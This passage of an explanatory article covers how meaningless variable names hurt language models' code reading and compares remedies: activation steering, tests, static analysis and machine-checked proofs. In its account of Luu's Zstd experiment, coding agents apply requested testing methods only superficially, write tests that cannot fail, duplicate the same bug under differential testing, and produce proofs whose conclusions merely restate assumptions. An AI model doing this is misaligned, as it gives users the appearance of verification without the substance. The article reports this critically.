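| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 91.6 | 81.1 | 86.2 |

Steering raised every score and recovered 28% to 107% of the loss. Telling the model in the prompt to focus on the same tokens worked less well in seven of the eight cases and about equally well in the eighth.

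The researchers report results for renaming alone for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 40.2% with meaningless names, and steering raised it to 78.3%. The questions were true-or-false, so random guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 40% has probably given many unusable answers or strongly favoured one answer, and part of the gain from steering may come from fixing that. On CRUXEval, accuracy fell less, from 83.1% to 74.5%, and steering raised it to 85.5%.

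The results also don't include steered runs on the original code. If steering improves those answers too, some of the gain is unrelated to names.

Steering made almost no difference when the researchers swapped the branches of an `if` statement or rewrote arithmetic in an equivalent form. On programs of 300 to 600 lines, obfuscation lowered accuracy by only two points, and steering recovered most of that loss.

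CodeSteer also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so users of commercial models can't apply it themselves. The experiments tested models on reading code, not writing it. Analysing existing code can't show which behaviour the user wanted.

### Tests and static analysis

The remedies so far try to improve the model's answer. A user can also check the finished program with methods that ignore what its names mean:

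| Check | What it can find in `count_overdue` | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A wrong result for one of the chosen inputs | Inputs and their correct results |
| Static analysis | A misspelled variable, or a date compared with text | Nothing for general faults, but a rule for anything specific to the task |
| Proof that the program doesn't crash | Any permitted input that would crash it | The permitted inputs and a description of the machine |
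| Proof of correct results | Any permitted input with a wrong result | An exact definition of "overdue" |

Tests check what a program does, regardless of its variable names, but someone has to decide what the correct result is. If the model writes both the program and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

This happened repeatedly in an experiment that Luu published in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent in Codex, had to implement the data compression format Zstd in Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts, most of which named a testing or proof method. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort, and the score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

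No prompt did much better than the rest, and the agent did better than average with no testing instructions. When a prompt named a method, the agent usually applied it superficially and relied on the ordinary tests it would have written anyway. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking, but the examples show why the tests missed so many errors.

Zstd reads some of its data in the reverse of the order in which it was written. The agents often failed to account for this, and then tested the code with data that was the same in both directions, so a program that handled the order wrongly would still pass. Other tests listed the wrong expected result, so only an incorrect program could pass them.

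Luu also told agents to use differential testing, which means writing two versions of a program and comparing their results. None of the agents wrote two complete versions. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they generally wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both. The renaming test has the same weakness, although the new names make the copies differ in some way.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Even without a statement of the goal, it can find a variable that has no value yet or a call to a function that doesn't exist. But `<` and `<=` are both valid ways to compare two dates, so it can't determine which one is correct for the library.

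Static analysis can also narrow down the code a model has to assess. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked models which methods in real Java projects implemented a particular algorithm, such as bubble sort. They first used static analysis to rule out methods that couldn't match. For instance, a filter for bubble sort might reject any method without a loop, regardless of the names in the code.

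The filters removed between 72% and 97.5% of the questions to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B) and raised F1 by up to 12 points. The improvement probably came from fewer false alarms, because the models had tended to give too many positive answers. The models still recognised most of the algorithms when the names were obscured. However, detection only helps if the user names the right algorithm.

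### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every permitted input, while tests cover only the inputs someone chose. The model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. A misleading name might make the model slower to find a proof, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

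Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is the machine instructions that the computer runs. Compiling normally discards local variable names, so false ones don't affect what the proofs cover.

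The proofs cover 239 entry points, places where a test program passes data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each test program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and operating system.

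Almost every program is meant not to crash, so Anthropic could apply the same kind of statement to many libraries. The proofs don't show that the libraries give the right results, since a function called `highest_price` can return the lowest price without ever crashing.

To prove that results are right, someone has to state mathematically what "right" means, and a model can get that statement wrong too. In Luu's experiment, agents proved that some Zstd calculations stayed within bounds, but the bugs were rarely in those calculations. Some proofs established nothing because their conclusions only repeated their assumptions.

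In other runs, agents proved facts about a calculation and then programmed it incorrectly. The proofs didn't catch the error because they weren't about the code that ran. The program should have added 0x7F00 (32,512) to a number made from two bytes. Many agents used `|`, which combines the bits of the two numbers without carrying, instead of `+`. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the program gives 32,512.

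Even a proof about the right code can prove the wrong property. Suppose the statement for `count_overdue` says the result must equal the number of due dates earlier than today. A checker will accept a proof that the program with `<` satisfies this for every possible list. If the library counts a loan due today as overdue, the program will miss those loans even though the proof is valid.

Luu's own short set of instructions scored best in Luu's comparison, although the agents only partly followed them. The instructions were to list plausible interpretations of the task and choose a check whose result depends on the interpretation. For `count_overdue`, that check is a list with a single loan due today. The agent can find this check without help, but the user has to say whether the answer should be 0 or 1.
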